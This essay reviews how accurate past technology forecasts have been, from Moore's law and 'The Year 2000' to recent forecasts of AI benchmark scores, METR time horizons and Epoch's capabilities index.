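An accurate trend line predicts only the quantity it plots. Farmer and Lafond's data show the cost of reading a human genome falling by more than half each year between 2001 and 2013. Somebody who extended that trend early on could have foreseen cheap sequencing and guessed that doctors would use it to diagnose inherited diseases. But one of its most widespread uses became a blood test during pregnancy that checks the fetus for conditions such as Down's syndrome. Nobody could have predicted that test from the price of sequencing alone, because it also depended on Dennis Lo's finding, published in 1997, that fragments of fetal DNA circulate in the mother's blood.

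Trend lines are more informative when people know what level of performance they need. Once carmakers knew roughly how cheap a battery had to be for an electric car to compete with a petrol one, they could use a forecast of battery prices to estimate when electric cars might sell. Forecasters have no such threshold when nobody has thought of a use, or when nobody knows what it requires. The same difficulty affects trends in AI capabilities.

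### Moore's law as a plan

Chipmakers helped make Moore's law come true. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, masks and test equipment, all at about the same time. A supplier that develops its product too early has no customers, and one that is late holds up everybody else. The companies therefore use a shared expectation of when the next generation will arrive to guide their work.

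In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association created its National Technology Roadmap as an industry-standard Moore's law, extended then-current trends to 2010, and made the roadmap international in 1999, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

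Mollick (2006) notes that scholars and journalists regard Moore's law as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies base their production goals on it. Mollick finds this view hard to reconcile with the law's performance. Moore, after all, changed the doubling time from one year to two when progress slowed.

The trend was almost 30 years old when the industry drew up the roadmap, so the roadmap cannot explain all of it. Nagy and colleagues also found exponential improvement in many technologies that had no comparable plan, including bulk chemicals. Coordination probably did more to keep chip progress regular than to make it possible.

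The chip industry did not follow its timetable closely. In its 1994 roadmap, it expected circuit features of 70 nanometres in 2010, but manufacturers were selling chips they labelled 65-nanometre by 2006 and 32-nanometre by 2010. Companies that know their rivals' schedule have a reason to beat it. Planning worked less well when a technique proved unexpectedly difficult. Chipmakers had hoped to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s, but did not use it in mass production until about 2019. In the meantime, they kept shrinking transistors by printing the finest patterns in several passes with older machines.

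## How past technology forecasts turned out

Chipmakers planned factories around the dates in their roadmap, so they soon learned when one was wrong. Most technology forecasts face no such check. According to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an essay from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies seems to have gone back to score their forecasts. Outsiders have since scored several collections of forecasts, with results ranging from 14 to 89 per cent correct. Much of that gap comes from how the outsiders scored them.

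### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list ran from cheap home video recorders to human hibernation. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that fewer than half had arrived in time.

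*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright reached this result. Eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that might still do so. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 passed. This rule was fairly strict. A forecast that five judges rated 2 and three rated 3 would fail with an average of 2.4, although most of the panel thought it had come true.

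Others have scored the same list and reached different totals. Andy Hines, a co-author of the 1994 review of forecasts, judged that 49 of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25 had come close. Kalevi Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20. Some items were easy to judge, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers. Albright's panel disagreed much more about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which is much vaguer.

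Kahn and Wiener expected to do far better than any of these totals. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Muehlhauser considers a mild reading, in which they gave most of the items a 65 to 90 per cent chance, so about 60 or more should have come true. He thinks they were more confident than that, because they gave odds of up to five to one in favour even to the 25 innovations on a separate "less likely" list.

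### Whether and when

The Tauri Group, an American consultancy that later became part of Bryce, carried out larger reviews for the US Department of Defense, beginning with about 300 forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises the second round, which Carie Mullins reported in 2012. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific and complete enough to assess, and found enough evidence to verify 1,055.

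In these reviews, a forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 was therefore correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. This rule can be generous. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 counts as correct under it. The level that year was about 370, but it passed 380 around 2005, well within the margin of roughly eight years.

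*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts based on numerical methods were the most accurate overall, but expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods are best for predicting when. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with only 14 per cent of longer-term forecasts.

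Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of long-term forecasts only, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents and covering population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. He set aside 12 extreme cases, leaving 423. The event happened at some point in 236 of these (56 per cent), but within the permitted margin in only 152 (36 per cent), which means many forecasts correctly predicted an event but got its timing wrong.

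Mullins also reports that long-term forecasters were as likely to name a date too early as too late. But this calculation includes only events that happened. If a forecaster predicted a cure by 1990 and it still does not exist, the forecast was too optimistic, but the average error leaves it out.

In the 2018 results, 52 of 78 forecasts from numerical trends (67 per cent) had come true at any date, compared with only 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33 per cent). This does not support the idea that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one document, the report on an early Delphi study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran at RAND in 1964. About half of the numerical forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural populations, which usually change slowly. The difference may therefore reflect these documents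 and their subjects more than the methods.

### What counts as coming true

Kott and Perconti (2018), who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel, a magazine article and an Army project. Ten senior Army scientists then made a total of 637 judgements on the predictions in their own fields.

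A technology counted as achieved if somebody anywhere in the world had built and qualified a complete system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. The assessors could also give partial credit, and most gave half a point to the prediction that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. Where assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave special weight to those who knew the field best.

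The average score was 0.76, and 81 per cent of the predictions scored at least half a point, which can be counted as correct. The share rose to 89 per cent when Kott and Perconti also counted predictions that pointed to a field where researchers had made significant advances and were still active. Homi Bhabha's 1955 prediction of controlled fusion within two decades would meet that last standard today.

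Kott and Perconti also removed qualifications from the original forecasts, so "technology X may be possible if research succeeds" became "technology X will be available". This could make a careful forecaster look wrong, or give a hesitant one credit for a firm prediction. They published two years before the 2020 deadline, so the assessors had to judge how things would stand by then.

Japan's results also depend heavily on partial credit. The country's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) reviewed its old Delphi surveys and found that roughly two-thirds of the topics in the 1971 survey had come true at least partly about 20 years later, but fewer than a third had come true fully.

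| Forecasts | Number | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list (Albright) | 100 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| The same list (Hines) | 100 | Clearly happened by 2000, in his judgement | 49% |
| Technology, up to 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | About 300 with the next row | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
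| Technology, 11 years or more ahead (Fye and colleagues) | See previous row | The same | 14% |
| Technology, 10 years or more ahead (Mullins) | 128 | The same, or within a stated range | 37% |
| Military technology for 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | 81 | Existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Fields, horizons and expertise

In several of these studies, forecasters did best on computers and information. About 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. In the military study, 38 predictions about sensors, networks and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

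Albright attributes this to the sustained improvement and falling costs that computing and communication had already shown by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to rely on, as they had with the price of solar panels. The economist John Kay makes a similar point about the Hudson Institute's forecasts. Someone who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics.

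The scoring may also have favoured information technology. A few soldiers with helmet cameras are enough to show that such a system exists, while a new tank has to meet targets for weight, speed and armour to count as a success. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are far from obvious.

The evidence on time horizons is less consistent. Fye and colleagues found a steep fall in accuracy after ten years. Mullins found almost no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years (34 per cent), 11 to 20 years (33 per cent) and more than 20 years (36 per cent). Both studies used the 30 per cent margin, which allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by three. Under a fixed margin of three years, the longer forecasts would probably look less accurate.

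Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those decades with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so scepticism like Rutherford's about atomic power was no safer. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

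*What we got wrong*, a paper from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, similarly argues that the hard part of forecasting is anticipating how people will respond to a technology. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles linked to the internet, worked but did not sell, while text messages began as a minor feature of mobile phones and became an instant success. Whether a forecast counts as failed can also depend on when it is judged. The paper counted automatic translation as a failed forecast, saying that translation would always need a human translator, but software now translates many texts that no translator checks.

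### What a percentage leaves out

Forecasters who choose their own questions can choose easy ones. Open Philanthropy gives the example of predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. The programmer Dan Luu found that the economist Bryan Caplan had been right 100 per cent of the time, largely by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. Luu scored the engineer Steve Yegge at 50 per cent, the futurist Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent. Someone who knew all of Caplan's bets would still have learned little about what inventors were going to produce.

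In 2022, the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by three science-fiction writers. It judged Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke right roughly half the time, and Robert Heinlein much less often. These figures have the same problem, because a writer who imagines strange machines may be wrong more often than Caplan and still say more about the future.

A fair test would compare forecasters with an ordinary educated person, or a simple trend line, on the same questions, but such comparisons are rarely available. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters said that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 5 per cent of the time, but the forecasters may still have done no better than a well-informed nurse would have.

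Mullins compared each method with random guessing, assuming that a guesser picked a date up to 36 years ahead and that the event happened within 59 years. Guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time under those assumptions, while expert forecasts succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. Mullins tested whether any method did significantly worse than guessing, found that none did, and concluded that every method did better. That does not follow, because failing to show that experts do worse than guessing is not evidence that they do better. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, does not find the comparison convincing either.

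Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to check. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy points out that the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Gordon and Helmer's experts predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although armies had used the bazooka since 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. About 41 per cent of the forecasts they verified needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

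Researchers usually drop the vaguest forecasts, so published scores describe the clearer ones. Luu found the predictions of the popular futurists Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt mostly too vague to score. Researchers also drop many clear forecasts because they cannot find the evidence to check them. Mullins could verify only 57 per cent of the assessable forecasts in 2018. If events that happened leave more records than events that did not, leaving out the unverifiable forecasts will make forecasters look more accurate than they were.

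Forecasters also tend to rate their own accuracy highly. Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67 per cent, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for himself. Both figures are well above Kahn and Wiener's scores, although they concern different predictions. More recently, the futurist Jim Carroll, in *Anyone can make a prediction*, used the AI system Claude to extract thousands of his own posts and grade the forecasts in them. The software makes it practical to check a whole career of forecasts. However, one of his categories is for forecasts that had "the direction right" but came too early, and readers still have to decide whether to count those as correct.

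### Hit rate and coverage

All of these studies measure the *hit rate*, the share of forecasts that came true, but not *coverage*, the share of important innovations that anyone had forecast. Suppose a panel makes 50 forecasts and 35 come true, so its hit rate is 70 per cent. If 100 innovations turned out to be important and the panel had correctly forecast only ten of them, its coverage is 10 per cent.

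A panel can raise its hit rate (the share of its forecasts that come true) by accepting lower coverage (the share of important innovations it forecast), or the reverse. Suppose there are 100 important innovations to forecast. If the panel keeps only its 20 safest forecasts, 19 might come true, for a hit rate of 95 per cent, but coverage falls to perhaps 3 per cent. If it publishes 500 speculative forecasts and 100 come true, 40 of them important, its hit rate is 20 per cent and its coverage is 40 per cent. A company choosing one project to fund would prefer a high hit rate, while a defence ministry worried about surprise might prefer high coverage, even if it had to investigate many false alarms.

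None of the retrospective studies discussed here measures coverage, the share of important developments that forecasters predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their own study and say it is common in the field. They consider missing an important technology as serious as predicting one that never appears, because an enemy may have developed the missed technology. EUISS deliberately examines only events that forecasters wrongly expected, not those they missed. The follow-up to the Radical Technology Inquirer did not calculate coverage either.

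Arthur C. Clarke made separate lists of inventions that people had long expected and inventions that took them by surprise, according to Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future*. The expected ones included cars, flying machines, submarines and telephones, along with immortality and teleportation. X-rays were among the surprises, and Rule Forty Two adds that radar or a nuclear reactor would have baffled Galileo. Clarke chose his examples to illustrate a point, so they don't show what share of inventions people foresaw. Whether an invention such as the nuclear reactor counts as a surprise also depends on when the forecast was made, since Wells was writing about atomic engines in 1914.

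To measure coverage properly, researchers would need historians to list important innovations without looking at any forecasts. They would then choose a date, such as 1967, and search everything published by then for predictions of each innovation. The hardest part would be deciding what counts as a match. Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses around the world. That might count as a forecast of the internet, but it doesn't mention web pages, search engines or online shops. If such broad statements count, coverage looks high even though a reader in 1967 would have learned little about what to build.

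Coverage can also be high simply because people have published so many ideas. A coverage figure is therefore useful only alongside the hit rate of the same forecasts.

The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) warns that relying only on historical data leads forecasters to overemphasize gradual innovation. Most of their predictions could come true even if they foresaw very few of the innovations that occurred.

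### Extensions and breakthroughs

If forecasting works by extending what already exists, most successful forecasts should be of extensions to existing techniques, and most failed forecasts should be of innovations that needed a breakthrough. Muehlhauser names the four forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list that Albright's panel rated highest and the four it rated lowest. Comparing these eight with the technology of 1967 is a small test of this idea.

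| Forecast | Panel's rating | What existed in 1967 | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide | High | Undersea cables and a commercial satellite over the Atlantic | Mostly extension |
| Pervasive business use of computers | High | Many large firms already used them | Extension |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | High | Satellites relayed television to large ground stations | Extension |
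| Many uses for lasers | High | Lasers had drilled diamonds and treated eyes | Extension |
| Human hibernation for hours or days | Low | Surgeons cooled patients briefly during heart operations | Breakthrough |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Low | Some animals hibernated | Breakthrough |
| Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and power | Low | An American test had dug a crater about 100 metres deep | Extension |
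| Cheap, reasonably effective missile defence from the ground | Low | Interceptors had hit dummy warheads in tests | Mostly extension |

The successful forecasts fit the claim well, with one partial exception. Kahn and Wiener suggested that worldwide communication might use "light pipes" three years before anyone made a clear enough glass fibre. But they had predicted cheap communication by any means, and engineers could have achieved that in other ways without such a fibre.

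Only two of the four failures clearly needed a breakthrough. American engineers already knew how to dig with nuclear explosives, but the method spread radioactive material and the public opposed it. Tests showed that missile defence was technically possible, but an enemy could add decoys or more warheads for less than it cost to stop them. The panel's low rating for nuclear explosives is also debatable. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, including one that created a reservoir and several that put out fires at gas wells.

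Kay's examples from the Hudson Institute's forecasts support the same correction. He writes that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people did not want them. There are no undersea colonies either, although Jacques Cousteau's divers had spent a month in a house on the floor of the Red Sea in 1963. In both cases forecasters were extending a technique that worked, but they misjudged how many people would want the result or what they would pay for it.

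The military predictions were similarly mixed. Predictions about sensing, such as palm-sized drones and cameras in soldiers' helmets, averaged 0.95. Most of them extended electronics that were already becoming smaller and cheaper in the 1990s. Predictions about direct-fire weapons, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, averaged only 0.50. Engineers had built experimental versions of both, but had yet to make them powerful and compact enough for the battlefield. In the 1990s, it was hard to know whether doing so would require a breakthrough or only steady improvement.

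These cases suggest that a forecast is more likely to come true if it predicts an extension of existing technology, though it can still fail. We can't tell from them how much more likely, because the eight forecasts from *The Year 2000* are the extremes of a list of 100. Hindsight can also affect how people classify the cases, as it does with the mRNA trials before the pandemic.

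## Which recent advances in AI were foreseen

It is hard to judge fairly, decades later, whether a forecast from 1967 needed a breakthrough. Recent AI offers a cleaner test because researchers publish most of their methods with a date, and since 2021 forecasters have given numerical predictions of AI test scores. Descriptions of a method from before it worked help show how well people foresaw *what* would work, and forecasts of test scores help show how well they foresaw *whether* and *when* AI would reach a given score.

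### The transformer

Most language AI since 2018 uses the transformer, a design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in June 2017. Earlier translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets a network use every word of the original and give more weight to the relevant ones. The 2017 team dropped the recurrent network and kept attention. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, so it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

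In May 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton ended a review of deep learning in *Nature* by describing how they expected its methods to develop. They thought recurrent networks would become much better at understanding documents after learning to attend to one part at a time. They were right about attention but did not foresee that it would replace the recurrent network. They also expected learning without human labels to become far more important, and language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text. But they expected much of the progress in computer vision to come from networks that learn by trial and error where to look, and few vision systems work that way.

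Researchers came closer twice by building part of the design. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, later helped invent the transformer. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network that he and two colleagues showed in 2021 to be equivalent to a simplified form of the transformer's attention. For 25 years hardly anyone saw what it could lead to. Like Campbell-Swinton's proposal for television, both pieces of work contributed to the invention more than they predicted it.

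The transformer's inventors foresaw some of its later uses. In 2017 they wrote that they planned to extend it from text to images, audio and video, and by the early 2020s researchers had done all three. In Kuusi and Meyer's terms, the inventors reasoned from a realised technique to promising targets.

### What larger language models learned to do

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, the amount of training text and the computing power. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found similar curves in 2017. Anyone who trusted the curves could expect a much larger model to predict text better.

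OpenAI's GPT-3, published that May, was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2 and did predict text better. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. A smaller version with 13 billion adjustable numbers did two-digit sums correctly about half the time, while the full version with 175 billion almost always got them right. Nobody could have predicted this improvement from the error curve. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth change in the error might hide large changes in what a model can do, so they expected surprises but could not say what they would be.

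GPT-2 showed in 2019 that a model trained only to predict text could translate and summarise a little, though badly. A careful reader of those results could have guessed that a bigger model would do both better, but not which new abilities would appear or how large a model would need to be to show them.

OpenAI later made narrower predictions. In 2023 it reported that it had forecast GPT-4's prediction error using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success on some programming problems using models trained with a thousandth. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued the same year that many sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looks smooth when a test gives partial credit. If so, abilities are more predictable than they seemed, but only after somebody has written a test for them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to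 Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from before the transformer. Someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. During training, they attempt many problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning makes them more likely to use the kinds of steps that led to correct answers.

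Researchers had published most of the ideas behind OpenAI's o1 before its release. In 2016 Google's AlphaGo showed that reinforcement learning could produce superhuman play at Go, a game whose rules determine the winner. In 2021 Andy Jones found that a program playing the board game Hex could make up for less training by using more computation to choose each move. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. In 2023 Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that plan ahead, joined OpenAI and wrote publicly that he would look for a general version of these planning methods, and he then helped build o1.

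The most striking forecast came from outside these projects, in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*. He imagined that by 2025 developers would build a large pre-trained transformer into a bigger system and train the whole system by reinforcement learning to pursue tasks, such as playing the board game Diplomacy. He described the technique as well as its effects, three years before o1. But he gave only an outline, and did not say that checkable problems in mathematics and programming would be the main training material. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post but notes that AI beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025, and that the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

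Even specialists who knew the goal were wrong about some of the details. In 2023 OpenAI researchers reported that a checker that graded each step of a solution was better at identifying correct solutions than one that graded only the result. Many people therefore expected step-by-step grading, or a search through branching lines of thought as in AlphaGo, to be essential. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, it listed both among its unsuccessful attempts; rewarding correct final answers had worked better.

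Survivorship bias affects these examples too, because nobody has counted the research directions from the same years that led nowhere. Formal forecasts of methods are rare. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one about Muon, a rule for adjusting a network during training, but Muon already existed, so even this was a forecast of adoption rather than invention. Developers did use Muon for two major Chinese models, but the forecaster had expected more work on improving it and called the outcome mixed.

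### Test scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a forecasting contest on four AI tests, with prize money for accurate probabilities. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50 per cent by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. The score in June 2022 was 50.3 per cent, according to his review *AI forecasting one year in*.

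The forecasters also expected the best system to score 57.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and it scored about 68. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast in recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower in recognising images altered to mislead the system.

The contest's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which explains part of the miss but probably not most of it. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the 2022 score.

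New methods explain much of the surprise. The 50.3 per cent came from Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working, attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. Researchers published these two techniques, chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting, in early 2022, after the contest had closed to entries. Google announced Minerva on the day the forecasts fell due, so the forecasters would have looked much more accurate if the announcement had come a day later.

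Forecasters could still have allowed for a new method without knowing what it would be. A commenter on Steinhardt's review points out that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its publication. Scores on new tests often jump like this because few people have yet tried to do well on them. A forecaster who had collected similar cases would have considered a jump on MATH more likely.

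In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions). One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three others on language and mathematics tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

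The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

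The institute has since set up a regular panel of AI experts. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the panel's median member was again substantially underestimating progress.

### Forecasts that were too fast

After the surprise of 2022, some forecasters overcorrected. For the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for 2023 was 76.3 per cent and the lower quartile was 70.7, but the result was 69.6. Steinhardt, who had registered his own forecasts by then, did better. In his review of them, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH score was slightly below the middle of his range and the MMLU score slightly above it.

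Bolder predictions were less accurate. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. None of the models solved one that year.

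At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = expert standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
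| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. The 2021 forecasts also covered less than a year, so the length of the forecast does not explain the difference in accuracy. One likely reason is that the new method was already public in 2025. OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, with scores of 24 per cent on FrontierMath and 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and many participants could extrapolate from the progress of reasoning models. In 2021 the forecasters had to allow for techniques that nobody had published. Two groups and a handful of tests are too few to prove this explanation.

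The survey also shows that test scores are a poor guide to revenue or public opinion. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Participants expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the same team found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion,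 slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The figure of 65 per cent depends on how the team combined its results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to limit their weight. The mean over individual predictions was 75 per cent and the median was 84 per cent. People who grade their own scenario have to make many small choices like this, though here the team chose the lowest of the three figures.

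### How long a task AI can finish

AI systems soon reach the top score on a test, which makes it useless for measuring trends. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, found a measure that lasts longer, called the 50 per cent time horizon. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that progress might recently have sped up.

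A reader could have made two different forecasts from that report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Nine months later, a doubling time of seven months would give about 2 hours 17 minutes, and one of four months about 4 hours 26 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, released in November. The forecast based on four-month doubling was much closer. But METR had so few tasks of that length that its margin of error ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, a range that includes both forecasts.

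The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. At 80 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes, hardly longer than that of older models. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about this figure.

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test set and removed flawed ones. Using the new set, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In March METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut equals about a third of one doubling, so it changes the growth rate far less than the choice of starting year does. Globaia, which charts global trends, gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onward, which is growth of about sevenfold a year.

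By April 2026 the best measured horizon was roughly 17 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer show whether the trend has continued. Longer tasks would help, but to time them METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

### The break of 2024

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines dozens of tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each question or test is and how able each model is. In the version it uses for a related mathematics index, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly is

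1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, one that is a unit better 73 per cent of the time, and one that is two units better 88 per cent of the time. For the main index, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until the end of 2025. The researchers tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the line, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. That date is less certain than the existence of a bend. When they repeated the analysis on resampled data, the middle 90 per cent of the best-fitting dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024. They did not test whether a smoothly steepening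 curve would fit as well as a sudden bend.

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but o1-preview came out in September 2024, just after that range ends. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth in time horizons from February or March 2024, also before o1-preview, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. Epoch AI, using a different fit to METR's data, dates the change to October, so whether it came before o1-preview depends partly on the statistical method.

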